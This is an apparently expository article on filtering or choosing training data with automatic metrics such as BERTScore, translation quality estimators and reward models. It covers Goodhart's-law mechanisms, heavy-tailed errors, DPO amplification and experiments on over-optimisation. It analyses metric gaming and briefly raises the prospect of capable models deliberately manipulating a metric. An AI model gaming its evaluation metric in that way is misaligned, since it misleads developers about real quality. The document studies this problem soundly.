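Some errors follow simple features of the text. If a metric gives extra credit for length, copied wording or stock phrases, the kept examples will be longer, closer to the original or more formulaic than the rest of the pool. Thousands of examples then share the same habit, and shared habits are what fine-tuning teaches. Other errors are idiosyncratic. One restatement might get a lucky score because the vector for an unusual surname happens to match something in the reference. The next lucky example is lucky for an unrelated reason, and the two have nothing in common to imitate. (BERTScore always gives the same pair of texts the same score, so strictly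 speaking all of its errors follow from the texts. An error is idiosyncratic for practical purposes if the pattern behind it is too intricate to learn from the training file.)

This example uses the top-10% row again and assumes that the model perfectly imitates everything learnable. If all the error is idiosyncratic, it averages out on new texts. The model's score then rises by 1.24 instead of 2.48, matching the rise in its target quality, and there is no metric gaming. However, the selection wastes data, because a perfect metric would have achieved the same improvement by keeping the top 26%. If all the error is learnable, the model's score rises by the full 2.48 but its target quality still rises by only 1.24. Half of the apparent improvement then comes from length, copying or other features that the metric overrates.

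Wrong details are an intermediate case. A model can't learn from a restatement that wrongly says "Thursday" which detail to get wrong in the next text. But if 5% of the kept restatements change a detail, a model that matches their distribution will change a detail about 5% of the time.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) gives a simple example of a learnable preference. An image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, went through repeated rounds of selection and retraining. It produced more and more aeroplanes, the class with the highest reward. The output as a whole can become lopsided in this way even if no individual picture is bad, though whether that counts as an error depends on what the developer wanted.

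In the cases so far, the target has always improved. It can get worse only if the features that raise the score make the text worse, so that $e$ tends to be high where $t$ is low. Suppose the error has twice the standard deviation of the target and a correlation of −0.6 with it. The top 10% by score would then score 2.83 above average but be 0.22 below average on the target. The target is most likely to get worse when the candidates differ little in quality and a lot in style, as they may when one capable model wrote them all.

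### When the filter also chooses the prompts

Applying one threshold across a whole pool also changes the mix of prompts. If answers to prompt $x$ pass at the rate $a(x)$ and answers in the whole pool pass at the rate $a$, that prompt's share of the training file is its original share multiplied by $a(x)/a$.

Suppose half the texts to restate are short and half are long, and the filter accepts 30% of restatements of short texts but only 2% of restatements of long ones. The overall acceptance rate is 16%, and short texts make up 94% of what the filter keeps. The total divergence is $\log(1/0.16) = 1.83$ nats. A quarter of this (0.46 nats) comes from the shift towards short texts, and the rest (1.37 nats) comes from the change in how the restatements read. The shift towards short texts counts as optimisation by this measure, but it may hardly raise the model's average score on a fixed set of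 test texts.

The same thing happens with correct answers to mathematics problems. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that most of a model's answers are accepted on problems it usually solves, while a problem it rarely solves needs many samples to yield one accepted answer. Davis and Recht show that the weighting of prompts depends on how the accepted answers are averaged. Counting every accepted answer once maximises the average probability of passing. Averaging over each prompt's accepted answers first comes close to maximising the average *logarithm* of that probability, which gives hard prompts more weight. Under both methods, a prompt with no accepted answers contributes nothing.

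Web filtering shows the effect on a larger scale. Gao trained a second classifier to recognise book-like text and ran it on web documents that had passed a quality filter. The share of book-like documents stayed roughly constant until the filter was discarding about 60% of the pool, then fell sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear earlier. A filter that selected only for good writing should have raised the share of book-like text, so the result suggests this one was partly selecting for a particular kind of web page.

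### Why preference pairs can pass on a bias more strongly

Imitation has a natural stopping point, which is the mix of answers in the training file. Preference training has a different one. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, write the DPO loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ as

$$-\log \sigma\left(\gamma \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \gamma\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right),$$

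where $\pi_0$ is the frozen copy of the model, $\sigma$ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is a setting. Only the difference between the two answers matters. If both restatements have the right facts and one stays closer to the original wording, the facts largely cancel out, and the pair teaches the model to stay close to the original.

DPO can turn a moderate preference in the data into a near-certain habit in the model. Suppose a model writes near-copies half the time, and a near-copy beats a free rewording in 70% of comparisons. In randomly drawn pairs, the winner is a near-copy 60% of the time, so fine-tuning on the winners alone raises the model's rate of near-copies from 50% to 60%. DPO on the same pairs reaches its lowest loss when the odds of a near-copy are $(0.7/0.3)^{1/\gamma}$. The model then writes near-copies 70% of the time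 if $\gamma = 1$, and 84% of the time if $\gamma = 0.5$. Liu and colleagues mostly used $\gamma = 0.05$, for which the odds would be over 20 million to one. Training stops long before that, and real restatements differ in more than one way, so these figures show only the direction in which the loss pushes the model.

Preference pairs amplify a good signal by the same mechanism. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, training on preference pairs chosen by gist raised the gist score far more than fine-tuning on winning reconstructions did. The two runs used different selection scores, so the comparison isn't clean, but the difference is in the direction the formula predicts.

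### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. Only one requires an adversary.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from the split into target and error described above. Any imperfect metric has some error, and selecting for a high score also selects for error that raises the score, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable. The target therefore improves less than the score does.

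*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the metric no longer tracks the target as it did. In a pool that is half gibberish, a higher BERTScore usually means a better restatement, but once the gibberish is removed, it may mostly mean more copying. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on answers where longer was better, which then gives high scores to answers that are far too long. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares extremal Goodhart to extrapolating a curve beyond the data, and considers it harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because behaviour can change abruptly.

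*Causal* Goodhart requires intervention, not just selection. If well-informed people write longer answers because they have more to say, a filter that favours length picks better answers. Training a model on those answers is arguably an intervention, because the model can learn to write longer answers without having more to say. The kept examples would then be better than average, but the model's own answers would only be longer. Learnable features can therefore cause problems even when the filter has chosen good examples.

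*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second agent with goals of its own. Website owners who write pages to get past a quality filter would count, as would the attackers in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, who tamper with the selection itself. In that study, mixing a limited amount of real data into the training set was not enough to undo the damage. A model that learns from a fixed file is not an adversary in this sense. Gao and colleagues left the adversarial case out of their 2022 study because their models were too weak to manipulate a metric deliberately. That assumption is less safe for current models that write their own candidates.

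Gao found that very strict web filtering made his models worse, and he attributed this to regressional Goodhart. His later paper with Schulman and Hilton gives a reason to doubt that explanation. If independent, normally distributed noise were the only problem, the target could never fall as the score rose. Whole kinds of text disappeared under the filtering, which looks more like extremal Goodhart.

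### Heavy tails, and where the bell curve misleads

Strict selection can behave quite differently when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are much more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses how the average target value of the selected examples changes as a threshold on $t + e$ rises without limit, with $t$ and $e$ independent. If the error has sufficiently light tails and the target has no upper limit, this average also grows without limit. If the error has heavy tails and the target has sufficiently lighter ones, the average falls back to that of the unfiltered pool, because the highest scores then come almost entirely from enormous errors, which carry no information about quality.

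We can crudely model a heavy tail with a metric that is accurate except for a bug, which adds ten standard deviations to the scores of one candidate in a thousand at random. The top 10% by score average 1.74 standard deviations above the pool's mean on the target, and the top 1% average 2.43 above. The top 0.1% are almost exactly the candidates with the bug, so their average quality is about the same as the whole pool's. A developer who tested the filter at 10% and at 1% would see quality improve and have good reason to make the filter stricter.

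*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes an even worse case. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the target's, the score and the target are *negatively* correlated among the top scores.

Language metrics may not have errors of this kind. BERTScore can't exceed 1, which rules out unlimited errors. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed in most tests, including one on 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The distribution of one model's scores for random token strings was ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are also light-tailed.

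Light tails are reassuring only if the error is also independent of the target. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which it is not. Suppose the metric is exactly right about very good and very bad texts, but noisy and unbiased about middling ones (those within one standard deviation of the average), with noise that varies twice as much as quality does. At a threshold of three standard deviations, middling texts with lucky scores already outnumber excellent ones by about 37 to 1. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the kept texts falls back to that of the pool, even though the metric's error has no heavy tail or overall bias. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some kind of dependence also explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw the target fall under strong optimisation, although the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed.

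## What happened when models were trained on data chosen by a metric?

Nobody can calculate in advance how much of a metric's error a model will learn, and the few experiments on the question have had different results. Selecting training data by BERTScore had little effect on either the model's BERTScore or the quality of its output. In machine translation, filtering usually helped, but in one language direction two of the three filters made the model worse, even when it was measured by the same metric the filter used.

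### Preference pairs chosen by BERTScore

Zhao and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the restating developer's plan, as a side test in their work on reading the internal states of language models. Each layer of a language model produces a vector, called an activation, for every token in a text. They trained a second model, the *inverter*, to write out the original text from the last token's activation at one layer. The texts are at most 64 tokens long, but a single vector still gives the inverter little information. Given the activation for a sentence about a 44-year-old Ms Montgomery with irregular periods and hot flashes, one inverter described an unnamed 45-year-old woman with the same complaints.

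The dataset has two questions about each text, one on its gist and one on a detail. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, answers them from the reconstruction alone. The same model then marks each answer from 0 to 4 against the original text, and dividing by 4 gives the gist and detail scores. In the BERTScore test, the inverter started with a gist score of 0.254.

To build the training data, the inverter generated eight reconstructions of each of 30,000 texts. The reconstruction with the highest BERTScore against the original became the preferred answer, and the one with the lowest became the rejected answer. Highly repetitive reconstructions could serve only as rejected answers, and the preferred answer had to match the original's names and numbers at least as well as the rejected one. Zhao and colleagues ranked the pairs by the gap in BERTScore and cut them down to 18,295, the same number as in a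 parallel run that used the gist score to choose pairs. They then trained the inverter with DPO and tested it on 1,560 new texts.

| Score that chose the pairs | BERTScore | Gist | Detail | Repetitive outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (before preference training) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.8% |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 | 0.0% |
| Gist | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 | 3.1% |
| Detail | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 | 1.5% |

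The BERTScore values in the table are rescaled. An output counts as repetitive if at least half of its four-token sequences are repeats.

The model learned almost nothing from the 18,295 pairs. This isn't metric gaming, because BERTScore, the metric used to select the data, didn't rise. Even the small losses in gist (0.007) and detail (0.003) may be chance. When Zhao and colleagues repeated another version of the training with five random seeds, the improvements in gist and detail had standard deviations of 0.010 and 0.009.

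### Why the BERTScore pairs taught so little

BERTScore stayed flat, which is a little surprising because training on high-scoring answers should normally raise the score. Zhao and colleagues conclude that BERTScore alone doesn't reliably indicate whether a reconstruction preserves the source's information, but this doesn't explain why the score didn't rise.

One likely reason is that the inverter had already learned most of what it could from pairs chosen by BERTScore. It had earlier been trained to reproduce the source texts token by token, and a model that gets closer to the source's exact tokens also tends to get a higher BERTScore. The result for Anchor F1, which measures overlap in names and numbers, fits this explanation. Anchor F1 also rewards matching the source's words, and training on pairs chosen by Anchor F1 raised that score by only 0.010.

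Many of the differences between the eight attempts may also have been due to chance, which a model can't learn to imitate. This fits the earlier evidence that BERTScore is poor at ranking several outputs of one system.

The experiment's setup also prevented the most obvious way of gaming BERTScore, which is to copy the source text. The inverter never sees that text, so it can't learn to stay close to the wording. A model that restates a text has the whole text in its prompt and could easily learn to copy from it. The flat result is therefore weak evidence that a BERTScore filter would be harmless for the developer whose model restates texts.

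This result also concerns preference pairs. Zhao and colleagues did fine-tune an inverter on winning reconstructions alone, which is closer to ordinary filtering, but they chose the winners using a blend of gist, detail and Anchor F1, not BERTScore.

### What the judge-chosen pairs changed

The other rows of the table show that the method could work with a different score. Training on pairs chosen by gist score clearly raised the gist and detail scores but lowered BERTScore by 0.076. A developer who compared the finished models by BERTScore would have picked one of the two models that had learned nothing.

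Different scores did lead to very different training data. When Zhao and colleagues compared 14 ways of choosing pairs, an equal blend of gist and detail picked the same winner and loser as Anchor F1 for only 14.2% of the texts that both could use. Small changes in a blend's weights had little effect on which pairs were chosen. Raising the weight of Anchor F1 from 20% to 30% left 97.8% of the pairs unchanged.

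The run trained only on winners allows a fair comparison between DPO and plain fine-tuning, because a DPO run used the same blend of scores.

| Training with the same blended score | Change in gist | Change in detail | Change in Anchor F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the winners | +0.003 | +0.009 | +0.013 |
| DPO on winners and losers | +0.080 | +0.068 | −0.004 |

DPO achieved nearly all of the improvement in gist and detail, while fine-tuning on the winners did slightly better on names and numbers.

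Zhao and colleagues ran up to six rounds of DPO with the blended score, each time sampling new reconstructions from the latest model and building new pairs. The reconstructions became more informative but also much more repetitive.

| Inverter | Stage | Gist | Detail | Repetitive outputs | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reading Llama-3.1-8B | before DPO | 0.346 | 0.433 | 1.5% | 29 |
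| | after round 1 | 0.443 | 0.501 | 10.8% | 41 |
| | after round 4 | 0.625 | 0.623 | 36.6% | 48 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, reading itself | before DPO | 0.438 | 0.508 | 0.3% | 26 |
| | after round 1 | 0.497 | 0.550 | 30.1% | 39 |
| | after round 4 | 0.572 | 0.602 | 55.5% | 47 |

More than half of the Mistral inverter's outputs became repetitive, although the rules barred such outputs from winning. Reconstructions with somewhat less repetition could still win. DPO only trains the model to favor winners over losers, so the model can learn to write texts unlike any of the winners.

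Whether repetition is a problem depends on the target. It barely lowers the gist score, because the model that answers the questions can still do so when a phrase is repeated, but it matters to a person who wants a readable reconstruction. Repetition sometimes destroyed information as well. On Wikipedia texts, a Llama-3.1-8B inverter got worse at details after DPO, and about 70% of that drop came from the about 13.4% of outputs that had collapsed into repetition.

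The gist and detail gains also need an independent check, because Qwen3-32B both chose the pairs and graded the results. On a sample of 2,000 answers, its grades had a rank correlation of 0.88 with those of two other judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. This agreement supports the grading, although all three language models may make the same errors.

A test on new kinds of text is more informative, because it used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge for some questions and fixed rules for others. After four rounds of DPO, a Llama-3.1-8B inverter's score for conveying what a harmful request was asking for rose from 0.64 to 0.77, and its score for conveying a patient's main complaint rose from 0.38 to 0.51. But the share of cases in which the answering model could recover the patient's age to within two years fell from 49% to 27%. The share with the correct sex fell from 96% to 70%, which is the same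 accuracy the answering model gets by guessing without any text. The improvement in general meaning therefore also appears with a different judge, but it came with a loss of simple facts that the selection scores rarely tested.

### A higher BERTScore with worse advice

BERTScore can also rise when the facts get worse. Hosen (2025), in *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, trained the open model Mistral-7B-Instruct to advise students who want to study abroad. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote all 2,676 training conversations, and scripts checked their format, length and duplication, but not their facts. BERTScore played no part in choosing the data, so the study tests it only as an evaluation metric, in a case where the reference answers contain errors.

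Hosen compared the fine-tuned model with the original on 50 held-out prompts, using Gemini's answers as the reference. Rescaled BERTScore rose from 0.098 to 0.161, and the word-overlap scores BLEU and ROUGE-L rose too. A Claude model judged the answers without being told which model wrote them. It preferred the original on 23 prompts and the fine-tuned model on 9, with 18 ties. On a scale from 0 to 3, it gave the original an average of 2.14 for accuracy and the fine-tuned model 1.74.

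Hosen then checked the most sensitive disagreements against official sources and found four confident errors by the fine-tuned model on questions that the original had answered correctly. In one, the fine-tuned model told international students in Australia that they could join Medicare, the public health scheme, after six months. They generally can't, and their visa requires them to hold special student health cover. Four errors are too few to estimate a rate, particularly since the search covered only prompts on which the judge had already marked the two models differently. The original model declined or hedged on only two of the 50 prompts, so it didn't win by refusing to answer.

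The training data contained the same kinds of error. For example, one of Gemini's answers stated that students qualify for Medicare after twelve months. In a random sample of 40 training answers, the Claude judge found a clear factual error in 11, or 16 including less certain cases. The fine-tuned model had become more like its training data, and BERTScore compared its answers with more text from the same source.

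The format may explain part of the increase. Gemini's instructions required headings and a closing list of "Action Steps" in every answer, so a model that learned only this layout would look more like the references. A developer who used BERTScore to filter candidate answers against such references would probably keep well-formatted ones, including many that repeated Gemini's mistakes.

Hosen blames the data for the decline, and the matching errors support this, but the study has no model trained on verified answers. To settle the question, Hosen suggests comparing the two models on prompts that resemble only correct training examples. If fine-tuning caused no decline on those prompts, the training method would not be to blame.

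### Translation models trained on filtered sentence pairs

Pombal and colleagues tested filtering directly in translation, comparing training data selected by three quality estimation metrics with a random sample. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small general-purpose model with no special training in translation, because a model that already translates well might show smaller differences.

The table gives the main results for English–Chinese. The columns are evaluation metrics, and a lower MetricX score is better.

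| Training pairs chosen by | COMETKIWI | xCOMET | MetricX | BLEU | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random sampling | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 21.70 | 59.71 |
| COMETKIWI | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 | 26.16 | 62.73 |
| xCOMET | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 | 24.16 | 59.05 |
| MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 | 23.07 | 61.87 |

Each filter produced the best model according to its own metric, but filtering with a different metric achieved most of the same improvement. The xCOMET filter raised xCOMET by 5.28 points, and the MetricX filter raised it by 4.34, or 82% as much. For the other two metrics, the best filter using a different metric achieved 82% and 90% of the improvement. If the metrics' errors were unrelated, at most 10% to 18% of each filter's gain on its own metric would reflect errors specific to that metric. But the metrics have similar designs and were trained on similar data, so the other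 82% to 90% could include errors they share.

Pombal and colleagues say the other three language directions support similar conclusions, but the results there are messier. This table shows how many of the nine evaluation metrics improved over the random sample.

| Direction | COMETKIWI filter | xCOMET filter | MetricX filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Chinese–English | 9 | 8 | 9 |
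| English–German | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| German–English | 9 | 1 | 1 |

Filtering won 82 of the 108 comparisons, and the COMETKIWI filter won all 36 of its own. In the three translation directions other than English–Chinese, the COMETKIWI-filtered model had better xCOMET and MetricX scores than the models trained on data selected by those metrics. This is hard to explain if the model had merely learned to score well on COMETKIWI.

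The xCOMET filter did badly in both German directions. For English–German, it raised xCOMET from 61.23 to 63.00, but five of the other eight metrics got worse, including the character-overlap score chrF, which fell from 50.75 to 39.61. This is the experiment's clearest sign of metric gaming. The four metrics that improved include both versions of xCOMET, one of which also uses a reference translation.

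For German–English, filtering with xCOMET lowered the model's xCOMET score from 80.22 to 79.51, and filtering with MetricX worsened its MetricX score from 5.94 to 7.34. Training on high-scoring examples should raise the score on similar inputs, so the most likely explanation is that the test inputs differed from the training inputs. The filters kept 0.8% of a huge pool, and the top-scoring pairs may have been unusually easy or uniform, which would leave the model poorly prepared for ordinary test sentences. This is a guess, because the published comparison reports the scores and the overlap between the training sets but doesn't describe the sentences.

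No human evaluators judged these filtered models. The study's human scores come from a separate analysis of metrics that choose among translations when a model is used, and Pombal and colleagues call for more human evaluation data. The case for the COMETKIWI filter therefore rests only on agreement among nine automatic metrics.

### Training on a model's own best translations

*MBR and QE Finetuning*, a Google study from 2023, included human judges. Its main experiment used a small English–German translation model with 375 million parameters. The model wrote 256 translations of each of about 30,000 sentences, and a metric picked one of the 256 for further training. In the *QE* version, the quality estimation form of MetricX picked the translation it scored highest. In the *MBR* version, BLEURT picked the translation most similar on average to the other 255.

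The study had no random-sample control, but it had something close, which was another copy of the model trained on its own ordinary output. That output came from beam search, which looks for a translation to which the model assigns a high probability and doesn't use a quality metric. Higher scores are better in this table.

| Training data | BLEURT | MetricX | COMET-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 76.78 | 80.52 | 57.79 |
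| own ordinary output | 76.14 | 79.99 | 57.08 |
| own output chosen by BLEURT (MBR) | 77.34 | 80.36 | 58.02 |
| own output chosen by MetricX (QE) | 77.24 | 81.25 | 59.63 |
| human translations | 77.49 | 81.53 | 60.95 |

Comparing the MBR version with the original model understates the benefit of selection. Its BLEURT score was higher than the original's and its MetricX score was slightly lower, which looks like mild metric gaming. But it did better than the model trained on unselected output on all six of the study's automatic metrics. Training on its own unselected output had made the model a little worse, and selection more than made up for this on BLEURT and COMET-20.

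Nine professional translators marked errors in the output of five systems. A major error counted 5 points and most minor ones 1, so lower averages are better. The original model averaged 1.422 points and the one trained on human translations 1.183. After the second model trained further on 200,000 of its own translations chosen by MetricX, its average fell to 1.099, about 7% lower. Its MetricX score rose only from 81.53 to 81.63, and its COMET-20 score from 60.95 to 61.11. If anything, the metrics understated the improvement, which is the opposite of what gaming them would produce. The result would be stronger if the translators had also rated the model trained on the same number of unselected translations, whose COMET-20 score fell to 60.06.

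Model translations selected by quality estimation (QE) could replace human translations when these were scarce. For English–Japanese, the study had only 1,000 human translations. Training on them raised the model's COMET-20 score from 47.04 to 50.96, while training on the model's own QE-selected translations of the same 1,000 sentences raised it to 51.39. Using QE-selected translations of 200,000 sentences, with no human translations, raised it to 53.73.

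The study also tested candidates from a stronger model, using the large language model PaLM-2 Bison to produce English–German translations for the small model to learn from. The small model scored 60.95 on COMET-20 after training on human translations. Training it further on PaLM-2's ordinary output raised the score to 61.61, compared with 62.35 for translations chosen by QE and 63.62 for those chosen by MBR. Switching to PaLM-2's translations therefore accounts for about half of the QE gain and a quarter of the MBR gain, and selection accounts for the rest. COMET-20 may slightly overrate the MBR version because it was trained on the same human ratings as BLEURT, but a newer version of MetricX also ranked the MBR version first.

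After the first MBR training, which used BLEURT, the researchers also used BLEURT to choose the model's final translations, again from a set of samples. The COMET-20 score dropped from 58.02 to 55.21, below the original model's 57.79. When they used MetricX for the final choice instead, the score rose to 60.03. *MBR and QE Finetuning* interprets this as overfitting to the selection metric. The BLEURT-trained model may have produced mostly samples that BLEURT scores highly, so using BLEURT to choose among them mostly selected for BLEURT's errors.

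### Filters that also rewrite

Developers can now use ready-made software for this kind of selection on general instruction data. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe CuratorKIT, an open-source library that generates training examples and filters them with an LLM judge. One filter checks whether the source passage supports an answer and by default rejects answers that score below 0.7 out of 1. Another averages scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. In a preference pair, the preferred answer must pass this second filter and the rejected answer must fail it, which removes pairs with little contrast.

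CuratorKIT can also repair answers that fail the second filter. A model can rewrite an answer to fix the main problem the judge identified, and the same judge then evaluates the new version. Selection can only reweight what is already in the pool, but a rewriting model could introduce phrases that make the judge more likely to accept an answer and that none of the original candidates contained.

The library lets developers plant false answers among the candidates and count how many the filter catches. This check is useful, but it doesn't measure what a model learns from the answers that pass. Bhattacharjee and colleagues leave the evidence on how well the filters and repairs work to a companion study.

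### Sorting the results

Most of these results fit one of the four possible outcomes of selection, but two of the German–English filters need a fifth category.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Selection metric and task both improve | COMETKIWI filter in all four directions (Pombal and colleagues); training on QE-chosen translations (*MBR and QE Finetuning*); pairs chosen by gist (Zhao and colleagues) |
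| Selection metric improves, task does not | xCOMET filter for English–German (Pombal and colleagues); pairs chosen by Anchor F1, with a small gain in the score (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Neither changes much | pairs chosen by BERTScore; fine-tuning on winners alone (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Task improves, selection metric falls | none |
| Both get worse | xCOMET and MetricX filters for German–English (Pombal and colleagues) |

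Of the results in the table, only the one for QE-chosen translations is supported by human ratings. The gist result came with the loss of facts such as a patient's age and sex. The advisor study is not in the table because no metric selected its data. The gist pairs lowered BERTScore while improving the reconstructions, but the fourth row is empty because BERTScore did not select those pairs.

For a developer, the result in the last row is less dangerous than the one in the second. If a model gets worse on the metric used to select its data, a developer can detect this by comparing it with a random-sample control. The English–German xCOMET model would have passed that check, and the damage showed up only in its scores on the other metrics.

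## Does stricter, repeated or more direct optimisation make the problem worse?

Most of the filters described so far ran once, at a single level of strictness. A developer who wants a bigger gain can raise the threshold, sample more answers per prompt, repeat the selection with the newly trained model, or skip selection and train directly on the metric. All of these usually raise the score further. Quality often improves for a while and then gets worse. The point where it starts to get worse varies a lot, and in one recent translation project the strictest filter was the best.

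### Raising the threshold

In 2021, Gao used his web filter to test the common belief that discarding more low-scoring text always produces a better language model. He filtered text from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, using OpenWebText2, a curated web collection, as the example of good text. The filter let some low-scoring pages through at random.

Gao built six training sets this way. The loosest filter discarded 41% of the documents and the strictest 93%, but all six sets were the same size. He trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on these sets and tested them on 13 tasks.

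Average accuracy rose at first and then fell. Some tasks showed no clear trend, but most of the others followed the same curve, with turning points that differed between tasks. The strictest filter produced the best model on almost none of the tasks. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from a book, performance dropped once the filter was discarding about 80% of documents, some way past the point where book-like text began to disappear from the training data. Gao's error bars cover only the uncertainty from the limited number of test questions, not the variation between training runs, so each task's exact peak is uncertain.

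Rehlinger (2026), in *LuxMT Technical Report*, got the opposite result at a similar level of strictness. Rehlinger fine-tuned the open model Gemma 3 to translate Luxembourgish into French and English, using sentence pairs from a Luxembourg broadcaster's news articles. A sentence-embedding model scored each pair by cosine similarity, and Rehlinger compared three thresholds.

| Training data | BERTScore | BLEURT |
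|---|---|---|
| none (original Gemma 3) | 93.8 | 77.2 |
| similarity of at least 0.90 | 93.6 | 77.6 |
| similarity of at least 0.95 | 94.0 | 78.1 |
| similarity of at least 0.99 | 94.4 | 78.8 |

The strictest threshold removed 85.2% of the corpus and gave the best model. In Gao's experiments, filters that kept about the same share of the data had already begun to lower scores on LAMBADA.

The difference probably comes from what the filters removed. Rehlinger points out that the broadcaster's articles aren't sentence-by-sentence translations of each other, so most of the pairs may be unsuitable for teaching translation. If so, a low similarity score is good evidence of a bad example. In Gao's pool, a low score often meant only that a page was a different kind of text, such as a novel or a medical abstract, and his models needed such text for some of the tests.

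The LuxMT comparison has weaknesses. The stricter sets were smaller and each model saw its set once, so the strictest model also trained for the fewest steps and had the least chance to drift from Gemma 3. Some of its lead may come from being damaged less by training, since training on the loosest set lowered BERTScore below that of the original model. Rehlinger also built the test set by using the same similarity score to rank sentence pairs from a tourist magazine, then checking the top ones by hand. The test therefore favours the close translations that the strictest filter keeps. No humans rated the output.

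### Filtering when computing power is plentiful

Gao could always fetch more raw text to replace what his filter discarded. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied filtering when the supply of text is limited and the developer has enough compute to train a large model on it many times. They took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, of which the loosest kept about half the tokens and the strictest kept 2.1%. They trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time and measured how well each predicted text from three other collections.

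The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the raw text than on four of the five filtered versions, and the gap showed no sign of closing. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the raw text than on any filtered version if trained for long enough. Adding documents with their words in random order even improved the larger models, presumably because such documents still show which words occur together.

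Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on raw text from a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl would overtake training on text selected by a standard filter at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. They put the largest training runs at about $5 \times 10^{26}$, 2,000 times less. The estimate is a long extrapolation, because their biggest sample had only 10 billion tokens. They still expect filtering to matter for anyone with less computing power.

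Saada and colleagues (2025) also followed up on Gao's study. According to Mohri and colleagues, they found that filtering with a quality classifier can improve benchmark results without making a model better at predicting high-quality text. This supports Gao's suspicion that such classifiers measure something other than quality, although it doesn't reproduce his curve.

These results concern pre-training, and there is good reason not to apply them to fine-tuning. Mohri and colleagues expect large models to cope with irrelevant text but not with wrong answers, such as many documents giving Copenhagen as the capital of France. They found few such wrong answers in Common Crawl. In the four subjects they checked, documents supporting the correct answer to a test question outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one.

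They also derive a condition for when filtering helps, using a simplified model that answers in proportion to similar training examples. Suppose a share $p$ of those examples is right, and the filter keeps a share $k_r$ of the right ones and $k_w$ of the wrong ones. The share of right examples after filtering is

$$p' = \frac{p\,k_r}{p\,k_r + (1-p)\,k_w},$$

which is higher than $p$ only if $k_w < k_r$. A BERTScore filter can fail this condition. If 90% of the candidate restatements are correct, and the filter keeps 10% of those but 20% of the false ones because the false ones are near-copies, the share of correct restatements falls from 90% to 82%. A larger model would not fix this, since it would only learn the filtered data more accurately.

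### Sampling more candidates

A developer can make best-of-n selection stricter by increasing n. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried this with summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post and picked the one that scored highest on either ROUGE, which counts words shared with a human-written summary, or a reward model trained on people's choices between summaries. People then compared the picks with the human-written summaries.

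Quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models, then declined faster. When two summaries came from models trained only on human examples, ROUGE matched people's preferences only about 57% of the time. For summaries from a better model, trained with human feedback, ROUGE fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while the reward models still matched people's preferences 62% of the time. A metric can therefore become useless as the candidates improve, even if it worked reasonably well on the first batch.

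Two years later, Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall more precisely. Since human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model as a stand-in for people and called its scores the "gold" scores. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and used these as the selection metric. For best-of-n, the average gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

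where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the divergence from the earlier best-of-n formula. The constant $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at the start, and $\beta$ how fast the metric's errors eat into the improvement. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it successfully up to $n = 60{,}000$.

The table shows an example with invented constants, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

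| Candidates per prompt | $d$ | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2,048 | 2.57 | 0.92 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, eight candidates achieve 80% of the possible gain, and sampling more than 147 makes the result worse. If $\beta$ were 0.5, the gain would peak at about six candidates, and best-of-8 would be slightly past the peak. A developer can't know the constants in advance, but Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and more training data also reduced the problem.

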